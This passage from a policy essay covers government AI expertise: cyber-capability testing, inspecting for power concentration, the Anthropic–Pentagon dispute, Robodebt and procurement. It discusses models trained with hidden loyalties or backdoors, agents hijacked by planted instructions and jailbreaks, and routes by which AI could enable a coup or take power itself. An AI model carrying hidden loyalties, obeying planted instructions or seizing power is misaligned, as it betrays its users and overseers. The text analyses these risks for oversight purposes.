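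The case shows why a government needs its own experts, but it is weaker evidence that the government needs an AI institute. The question was mathematical, and the agency that answered it exists to protect computer systems and would have cryptographers even if no one tested AI.

AI testers would be more useful for judging how soon someone else's model could find the same weaknesses, because that determines how quickly everyone must switch to safer standards. In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the same lag applied here, counting from the day of the announcement, open-weight models could find the weaknesses between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of that year, which would leave little or no margin. But nobody has shown that the lag in hacking also holds for mathematics,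 and the models that made these discoveries weren't on sale.

### Does testing help if anyone can download a model?

A critic could call all this testing futile because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, whatever the tests find. Defenders reply that testing the best closed models gives warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

The lag between closed and open-weight models still gives some warning, but it is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on individual hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to one from the previous November. Open-weight models are also cheaper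 to run. One attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, though that model didn't get as far.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model released six months earlier. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two private security firms had rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These results can all be right, because the testers measured different skills. An official who saw only the firms' results might have concluded that there was no time left to prepare.

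The value of a warning depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new hacking ability would cost a country £300 million in the year after criminals got hold of it, and that each month of preparation would prevent £30 million of that loss. Four months' warning would save £120 million, and seven months' would save £210 million. Government testing would account for only part of that saving, because developers announce what their models can do and defenders would respond to those announcements anyway. If the official test leads defenders to start preparing one month sooner, it is worth £30 million.

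Testing cannot prevent misuse of a model that is already public, but it can warn defenders. For hacking, that warning is useful enough to justify some spending, because organisations can repair many software flaws within months. The case is much weaker for biology, where a few months' notice gives less protection because new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. Biological tests are most useful before an open-weight release, when the developer can still change its plans, but a foreign developer may not offer its model for testing.

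### Who would test without the state

Much of this work would continue. Anthropic ran its own chemical, biological and cyber tests on Mythos Preview, and Scale could write more question sets like DualChem. Security firms would keep testing open-weight models, at least for hacking, because their customers want to know what threats they face. Companies would have less reason to run expensive trials with volunteers or to agree on a common baseline. They would also lack most of the classified knowledge.

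Ordinary agencies could fill some of the gaps. Britain's cyber agency could probably take over the hacking tests if it hired some of AISI's staff. Defence and health laboratories know far more about pathogens than most AI specialists, but they would have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A laboratory that skipped that work would tell ministers that a model was less dangerous than it was.

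## Detecting concentration of power by companies or governments

A president, a general or a chief executive could also misuse an obedient model to take or keep power, and would start with far more resources than a criminal.

Leaders who try to concentrate power have always depended on people who could refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. An obedient model running armed drones in the commander's place would have carried out the order. Executives face a milder check, because engineers who dislike a project can resign, talk to journalists or work slowly.

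### Three routes to power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power without the cooperation that coups have needed until now, and describes three ways this could happen.

- AI loyal to leaders. The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions. None of this has to be secret, since most people expect a system to obey whoever is in charge.
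- Hidden loyalties. Someone with influence over training makes a model serve them while it appears to serve its users. If an army or a ministry then adopts the model, it adopts the loyalty too.
- Exclusive access. A few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else, perhaps because a company keeps its best model to itself. They could then plan, persuade and hack far better than the people trying to stop them.

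Easy alignment makes the first of these more dangerous. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that plotters would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. If alignment is easy, plotters don't have this reason to hesitate.

### How strong is the argument?

No one has yet carried out a coup like this, so the case relies on reasoning about incentives and comparisons with ordinary coups, and any probability given for such a coup is a guess.

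One criticism is that replacing people with AI takes time. Soldiers and police still do most of the physical work of controlling a country, and governments are slow to change how they operate. A plotter wouldn't need to replace the whole army, but small groups of loyal soldiers could stage coups long before AI, so AI has to do more for a plotter than reduce the number of soldiers needed. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup is close, though it becomes weaker as armies buy more autonomous weapons.

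Rivals would also have AI. Open-weight models catch up within months, at least in hacking, so exclusive access to a given ability may not last long. But that lag only covers models that outsiders have tested, and a company could be further ahead with a secret model. Even a few months might be enough to concentrate power if the company used its lead to speed up its own research.

The report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. This would protect well against customers, but much less well against the people who decide what the models refuse.

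### What inspectors would examine

Inspectors first decide whether to inspect only the largest developers or also the ministries and armed forces that use their models. Inspecting only companies is easier, but a government that does so will fail to detect its own leaders concentrating power. The inspectors then ask for five kinds of evidence.

| What inspectors examine | What it can reveal | What it misses |
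|---|---|---|
| Who may direct internal models | An executive who can give instructions without anyone else's approval | Informal power, such as staff who never contradict the founder |
| Who gets the best versions | Models far stronger than those on sale, or versions with fewer restrictions for a favoured few | Versions that nobody declared |
| How the organisation allocates computing power | A large project that the board doesn't know about | What a declared project is really for |
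| What the training instructions say | Rules that put one person's wishes above the law | Differences between the instructions and the actual training |
| Who reads the logs | Senior people whose use nobody reviews | Use that left no log |

Inspectors can sensibly start with the list of who is allowed to direct the models, because it is easy to check and helps them decide where to look next. Announced visits cause less disruption than unannounced ones, but they give a plotter time to hide evidence.

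To find out who gets the best versions, inspectors have to run the strongest internal model themselves and compare it with the strongest one on sale. Some gap is normal, since every developer tests models before releasing them, but the developer would need to explain an internal model that is a year ahead and available to only 20 people.

Auditors can check a company's reported use of computing power against physical records. Suppose the company's chips could run for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter, declared projects account for 88 million, and idle time and repairs account for 7 million. The remaining 5 million hours may reflect a bookkeeping error or a hidden project.

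Hidden loyalties are the hardest to find, because a model whose loyalty affects its behavior only in rare situations will pass most tests. As with misalignment, inspectors can probably learn more from the training records than from the finished model. They can check who was able to change the training and whether each change needed approval from a second team.

Logs are useful only if inspectors choose well which ones to read. Suppose a company uses its internal models in 10 million sessions a month, and 50 of them are part of a plot. Inspectors who read 2,000 sessions at random have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 50. If the list of permissions shows that a dozen people can use the strongest model without approval, and those people account for 20,000 sessions, reading 2,000 of theirs raises the chance to more than 99%. That assumes the plotters are among the dozen and used their own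 accounts. The inspectors would also have to recognise that the sessions were part of a plot.

An inspection has failed if the company chooses which records the inspectors see, or if executives can find out which employees talked to them. It is also a bad sign if a team has inspected for years without ever asking for something the company didn't want to give.

### Why market shares are a poor guide

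Competition authorities already have a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Suppose four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the computing power used for frontier models. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. A merger of the two smallest companies here would raise the index by 400, to 3,400, so the authorities would probably challenge it, but no law forbids a market from having an index of 3,000.

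The index is a poor proxy for political power because it ignores what companies do with their computing. Suppose the four companies, in the same order as before, each keep 5%, 5%, 10% and 80% of their computing for their own use. The smallest company then has 59% of all the computing used internally, although it contributes least to the index.

The index also doesn't measure who gives the orders. If one president could direct all four companies, the index would still be 3,000, though counting them as a single body would give 10,000, the maximum. Breaking up a company lowers the index even if nobody can overrule the chief executive of either half. The index is easy to calculate and useful for monitoring mergers, but it can't replace an inspection. A concentrated market may be easier to inspect, since four companies take less work than forty.

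### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over who decides how the military may use AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but in July 2025 the department still awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

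That autumn the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labeled a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or disrupt military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company altogether.

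Hegseth applied the label under two laws, one broader than the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the label under the narrower law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the broader law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but read the broader one as not requiring a bad motive.

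The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

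Anthropic and the Pentagon each accused the other of taking too much power. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is a serious complaint because voters can't remove a company as they can a government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. But Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

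Part of the dispute was technical. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, or that the model might contain backdoors. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how this could happen. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a later version. The appeals court accepted that this was a risk, because the department can't keep using the same model forever.

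Even if alignment is easy, a supplier could use a sabotaged update to give a model a hidden loyalty. The department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude, but Lin noted in the order that the record did not discuss why those tests might miss hidden biases. In-house experts could have estimated how much the tests would miss. At a hearing in May, an appeals judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

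Better evidence would have been more useful to the judges and to Congress than to the department, which might not have changed its mind if Lin was right that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The letters that congressional committees received did not describe what less drastic measures the department had considered. Better evidence would still not have settled who should decide how an army uses AI.

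### Who inspects the government?

An institute under ministers is well placed to inspect companies because it can see classified material and hire specialists who already know the models. But ministers set its budget, choose its leaders and can keep its reports private. They might also never ask it to look at their own departments. Former officials have raised concerns about White House influence over CAISI.

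Legislative committees can summon ministers and publish what they learn. But they usually lack technical staff, and a governing party with a majority may not want to embarrass its own leaders.

Courts are more independent and can make a government hand over documents. Anthropic saw some of the papers behind the label only after it sued. But courts have to wait for someone to sue, depend on the evidence the parties bring, and often defer to governments on security. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the label. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. By then the label had been in force for a month, and the court didn't rule on whether it was lawful until September.

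Judges can also work as inspectors. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is required to have held high judicial office, oversees how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers and doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. A similar commissioner could read the logs of a government's own AI systems.

Audit bodies have experience tracing money and checking who approved what, which is much of the work of detecting concentration of power. The US Government Accountability Office reports to Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves for ten years, and ministers cannot dismiss them. Neither body can order a department to stop an activity, and most audits look at past events.

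*AI-enabled coups* recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. For example, the ministers' institute could keep inspecting companies, while a small team in the audit office is given the legal right to see the same records. That team would also inspect the government's own use of AI and report to the legislature. This would duplicate some work, but a minister who wanted to hide a finding would have to silence both bodies and would control only the institute.

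### Expertise as a source of state power

A government can use its AI expertise for its own ends. Inspectors learn which models are strongest, how to get around their safeguards and which employees control the models. This knowledge would help a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents.

Testing also gives the state access that almost nobody else has. The state can use models without safeguards and, under the voluntary American framework, receives strong hacking models before the trusted partners do. *AI-enabled coups* warns about this kind of exclusive access, and here the public pays for it in the name of safety.

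AI expertise makes it easier for a government to do without companies that refuse its requests. In 2026 the US defence department wanted a capable model without Anthropic's limits and had to negotiate for one. A government with enough skilled staff and computing power could train or adapt its own model, and no supplier's contract would then limit how it used that model. A supplier's power to refuse was already a weak check on the government, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

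Inspection may also strengthen large companies if no others can afford to comply. Krasodomski (2026) raises a similar worry in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, arguing that Anthropic's warnings of danger deserve to be taken seriously but should not be used as cover for entrenching American labs.

These are good reasons to be careful about what kind of expertise a government builds. People who can run and modify powerful models add a lot to a government's power, while people who can only read records and report on them add much less, especially if they work for the legislature. Large states also have AI specialists in their intelligence agencies, so closing a civilian institute would leave the government almost as powerful as before, with fewer people watching it.

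Inspections could still make a country less safe overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they cut the yearly chance of a company seizing power from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, that gain would be lost if inspections also raised the chance of the government seizing power by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such small probabilities. But where courts and legislatures are already weak, inspections probably increase the risk from the government more than they reduce the risk from companies, and an inspectorate that answers to the ruler would do more harm than good.

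Where they are strong, a few rules would reduce the danger. Testers could delete models that lack safeguards once a test is over, and an outside auditor could read the logs of what the testers did with them. The staff who inspect models should not work for the agencies that use them against people.

### Who would look without state inspectors

Companies would keep some internal controls, because a rogue executive harms shareholders as well as the public. Those controls work worst against an executive who chose the board. Employees would probably give the best warning, since an engineer told to secretly change a model's instructions can go to a journalist. That protection shrinks as AI does more of the engineering.

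Ordinary agencies would each see part of the problem. Competition authorities would track mergers, auditors would check what ministries spend, and courts would hear disputes like Anthropic's. None of them would routinely ask who can give orders to a company's most powerful internal model. Inspection, if it works, would therefore add a lot to what these agencies do, but we have little experience to show that it would work. If inspectors looked in the wrong place and reported no problems, everyone else could stop looking.

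## Buying and deploying AI in public services

Governments also buy AI for their own use, for example to answer letters, check benefit claims and look for fraud. If alignment is easy, these systems will do what the agency intends, so a lot depends on whether the agency intends something lawful and sensible. Aligned models still make mistakes, such as misreading a badly scanned form, so the agency also has to check that the product works.

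### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm software can do when it works as officials specified. It used simple arithmetic rather than a modern AI model. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year, although the law required the government to use what people earned each fortnight.

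Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging over the year would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under invented rules in which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

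An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. RNZ (2025) reported that in a 2020 settlement the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million and pay another A$112 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Refunds and compensation therefore come to about A$1.3 billion. Chronicle.lu gives a total of A$2.4 billion, which seems to include debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

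The scheme also lost money. AAP reported that it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, when the government had expected to save A$4.7 billion. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### What was missing?

Good legal advice was available from the start. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the Department of Social Services learned from its lawyers in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

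Honesty was scarcer. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the investigators blamed departmental shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that officials' advice was misleading.

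Technical expertise mattered less, because anyone who worked through a few past cases by hand could have seen that averaging gave wrong answers. The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging until November 2019. An expert inside the department would probably have had the same trouble as the lawyers. But a test on past cases would also have shown that the expected savings, a large part of the scheme's appeal, were far too high. Experts would have helped most if they had worked outside the department and been free to publish.

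The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and to let independent experts examine the rules behind them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes warned that preventing another such scheme would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

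### Decide whether AI suits the job

An agency should first identify the decision it wants help with, who has the legal power to make it, and how serious a mistake would be. A lawyer should confirm in writing that the law allows the proposed method before anyone asks a supplier for a price. The agency should then compare AI with simpler options, such as a shorter form, a database search or more staff. AI suits jobs with many similar cases where somebody can check the answers and correct mistakes.

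Buyers without technical staff often start with a product they have seen demonstrated and then look for a use for it. They also tend to accept the forecast savings. Robodebt saved less than 9% of what was forecast. The royal commission recommended that the departments involved give the finance department the data and assumptions behind such forecasts so it could test them.

### Write requirements that can be tested

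A requirement is testable if two people who disagree about whether a product meets it could settle the matter by running the product. "The system must be fair and accurate" isn't testable. "The system must be 95% accurate" is clearer but can still mislead.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a system correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones. It will flag 190 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so 72% of the claims it flags will be honest. A buyer who doesn't do this calculation may think that only 5% will be. A better requirement would limit the share of flagged claims that are honest and set a minimum number of frauds the system must catch.

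The agency also chooses whether the system will decide cases or only advise staff. Advice is safer only if staff have the time and authority to disagree with it.

### Trial systems on the agency's own cases

Next, the agency gives each supplier's system the same past cases, with the known right answers removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the US defence department run tests like this before awarding a contract, and that it favour tests built for a particular use over broad commercial ones.

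In a hypothetical trial, a system gets 15 of 300 benefit cases wrong, an error rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. An office using it to decide 50,000 claims a month could therefore expect roughly 1,500 to 4,000 wrong decisions a month. The average can also hide a higher error rate for some groups. If 30 of the 300 claimants were self-employed and the system got 6 of their cases wrong, its error rate for self-employed people would be 20%.

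A buyer without technical staff tends to let the supplier choose the test cases, or to test the system without the people who will use it. In a US military programme on autonomous air combat, test pilots who could override the system often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Benefit officers might make the opposite mistake and approve whatever the system recommends. A trial should therefore compare staff working alone with staff using the system.

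### Set contract terms on data, updates and exit

The contract should state who owns the data, whether the supplier may train models on it, and who keeps the records of each decision. It should also give the agency notice of every update and time to repeat the trial, because an update can change a system's answers even if its name stays the same. With an open-weight model, the agency can keep the exact version it tested, but must then make its own security fixes.

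An exit clause commits the supplier to hand over data in a format that others can use and to keep the service running while a replacement starts. A buyer without technical staff may be unable to use that right to leave, because only the supplier understands how the system connects to the agency's records. Using several suppliers makes an agency less dependent on any one of them. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the US defence department made agreements with eight vendors for AI on classified networks. However, each extra supplier gives the agency another system to test.

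### Monitor use and stop failing systems

Once a system is running, staff check a random sample of its decisions every month. Counting appeals is cheaper, but it misses people who pay a debt they don't owe because they are frightened or can't find the paperwork. The agency sets an error limit in advance and names the person who must stop the system if errors exceed it. For instance, the agency might suspend debt notices if reviewers find more than 10 errors in a sample of 200.

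Buyers without technical staff often monitor whether the system is running and how many cases it has closed. A system that wrongly rejects everyone would score well on both measures. The agency also needs enough trained staff to handle urgent cases by hand if it has to stop the system.

### Current practice in the US and Britain

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos on AI in federal agencies. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, and stop using those that fall short of its minimum practices. M-25-22 covers purchasing, including data ownership, dependence on a single supplier, and limits on training public models with government data. The General Services Administration buys goods and services for other federal agencies, and its *AI strategies and compliance plan* explains how it will comply.

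The GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try models before buying them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced in March that CAISI would help agencies measure how well AI systems perform in the agencies' own work, before and after deployment. According to MeriTalk, CAISI's role includes choosing and interpreting tests. USAi was free at first, but the GSA decided in 2026 to charge for it, which could discourage small agencies from testing.

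The British government has its own team of engineers, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which has built tools such as Consult, a program that sorts responses to public consultations. Results for ready-made products are mixed. In 2025 the Government Digital Service published the results of a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and did not find robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and an agency would learn more by measuring how long the public waits for an answer.

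### CAISSI's evaluations of Chinese models

Some agencies will want to buy products built on Chinese open-weight models, which are often cheap. CAISSI has tested several of these models, mostly under its old name, CAISI.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to be hijacked, meaning that they followed malicious instructions someone had planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four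 times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result should worry any agency that wants a model to read its email. The propaganda result matters for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but hardly for one that sorts invoices. In the same announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Neither result supports that claim. His argument was about trade, and it would have been the same if the foreign model had good security.

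The results also went out of date quickly. In the 2025 tests, one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, it was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which were private, it performed more like a model that was eight months old, so a buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated it.

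CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on the Chinese model. The model also seemed to resist purpose-built attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than American closed ones. CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own servers, so the results may not apply to the service Z.ai sells.

Other tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, which is of little use to a buyer such as a council choosing software to answer letters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

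### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that Airbnb uses infrastructure in the United States to run customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Bot Mutiny saw no allegation that the companies had broken the law.

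The committees have two security concerns, both reasonable: Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and companies often can't tell which model is inside a product. Running a model on American servers can keep data away from its developer, but it doesn't remove any backdoor in the model. The foreword describes break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a DeepSeek model, but a rule against buying Chinese models would not have stopped that attacker from downloading one.

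Much of the rest concerns trade and industrial policy. The committees object to state subsidies, low prices and China's plan to make other countries dependent on its technology, and want the United States to build an open-weight alternative. They also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities, which is a dispute over intellectual property. These may be good reasons for a government to act, but they don't show that a particular product is unsafe.

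*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers whatever country the models came from. Another would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban by country is crude, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had, but a buyer without technical staff can apply it. A ban is easier to defend for sensitive systems, where a hidden fault could do great damage and tests might miss it, than for everyday office work.

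### A central team or experts in each agency?

AI specialists are expensive, which favours a central team. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* points out that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that price, three experts in each of 24 agencies would cost about $25 million a year, and a central team of 20 would cost $7 million. A central team also sees many suppliers and can reuse its tests and contracts.

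Experts inside an agency know its cases, its law and its staff. They would know, for example, that self-employed people often have incomplete records, and would make sure the trial included enough of these people. They are also there when something goes wrong. But their managers may want the project to go ahead, which is a serious weakness if the project is another Robodebt.

The best arrangement is probably a central team that tests products and writes standard contract terms, with one or two people in each large agency who choose the cases and monitor the results. The central team should be able to send its findings to an auditor or the legislature as well as to the agency. A small agency that buys one system every few years doesn't need its own expert.

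### When an evaluation team pays for itself

Suppose a government spends £2 million on a team to evaluate the AI in a £200 million programme. The team pays for itself if it makes the programme 1% more valuable. That threshold is higher if the team costs £2 million every year, and lower if the team works on several programmes.

| Cost of the team | Spending it can improve | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
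| £2 million once | £200 million | 1% |
| £2 million a year for five years | £200 million over five years | 5% |
| £2 million a year for five years | Four programmes of £200 million each | 1.25% |

If the supplier would have fixed half of the problems anyway, the team has to find twice as many.

When a scheme might fail badly, the chance of stopping it matters more than small improvements. The royal commission put Robodebt's net cost at about A$565 million, a figure the minister Bill Shorten quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. To break even, a team costing A$4 million a year for five years would have needed only a 3.5% chance of preventing that loss. Officials who had ignored their lawyers might well have ignored the team too, but if the team could publish its results, its chance would probably have been better than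 3.5%.

### Buying without in-house experts

Without technical staff, agencies would rely on suppliers' demonstrations, other customers' experience and consultants. These sources would often be good enough for common products such as transcription software, because thousands of other buyers would notice the same faults and complain. Consultants can run a competent trial, but the agency decides what to ask them. In 2017 the department running Robodebt hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

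Auditors, ombudsmen and courts would still examine failures, but usually only after people had been harmed. In-house experts are therefore most useful where a system makes decisions about individuals. People who receive a false debt notice can't switch to another government, so the agency has less reason than a company to notice that its system doesn't work.

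## Measuring AI systems and setting standards

If every agency tests AI products for itself, many will repeat the same work. A trusted test of how often a product makes mistakes is what economists call a public good, because many buyers can use the result without using it up, and it is hard to keep it from people who haven't paid.

Suppose a good test costs £500,000 and saves each of 400 buyers £5,000. It would save £2 million in total, but no single buyer would pay for it. A testing firm could sell the results, but its first customers could pass them on. *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott, 2012), a review written for NIST, adds that measurement methods are valuable only if many people use the same ones. Companies invest too little in these methods because most of the benefit goes to others.

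Sellers can afford to pay for tests, but they prefer ones that make their products look good, and they can get such results without lying. A model exactly as good as its rival has an even chance of beating it on any one test. If its developer runs ten independent tests, the model has about a 95% chance of winning at least three, and the developer can advertise only the wins.

### Methods, standards and laws

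A measurement method produces a number, as when a tester runs face recognition software on a set of photos and counts the searches that fail. It doesn't determine what number is good enough. A voluntary standard is an agreed way of doing something, which companies may follow and buyers may ask for in a contract. People must comply with a legal requirement.

A measurement agency like NIST can develop methods without deciding what the law should require. A legislature that writes a method into law has to choose a pass mark and update it as the technology improves.

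### Define the quantity

The team first writes down what a score is supposed to mean. The score can measure one broad ability, such as reasoning, or several narrow ones. Narrow abilities are easier to define and test, but a buyer may need to know about all of them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, can mean many things.

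A vague definition lets people apply a result to the wrong product. Much of the debate about bias in face recognition cited two studies that found poor accuracy on black women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that those studies tested software that classifies people by sex, a different task from identifying them.

### Choose the tasks and keep them secret

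Next, the team chooses tasks that represent the work it cares about. It can draw them at random from real cases, or pick them deliberately to include rare but important ones. Using an existing exam takes less work but can give misleading results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large ones. Fewer than 10% of the tests they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

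As with the DualChem chemistry test, the team should keep the questions secret so that no developer trains a model on them. A model that does much better on old, public questions than on new ones of the same kind may have been trained on the public ones. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding bad questions, so the team should let a few independent experts check them, and it should publish each set after retiring it.

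### Estimate the error

A score is only an estimate of how well a model would do on similar questions. For the best model on DualChem, which got about 67% of the 600 questions right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) = 0.038,

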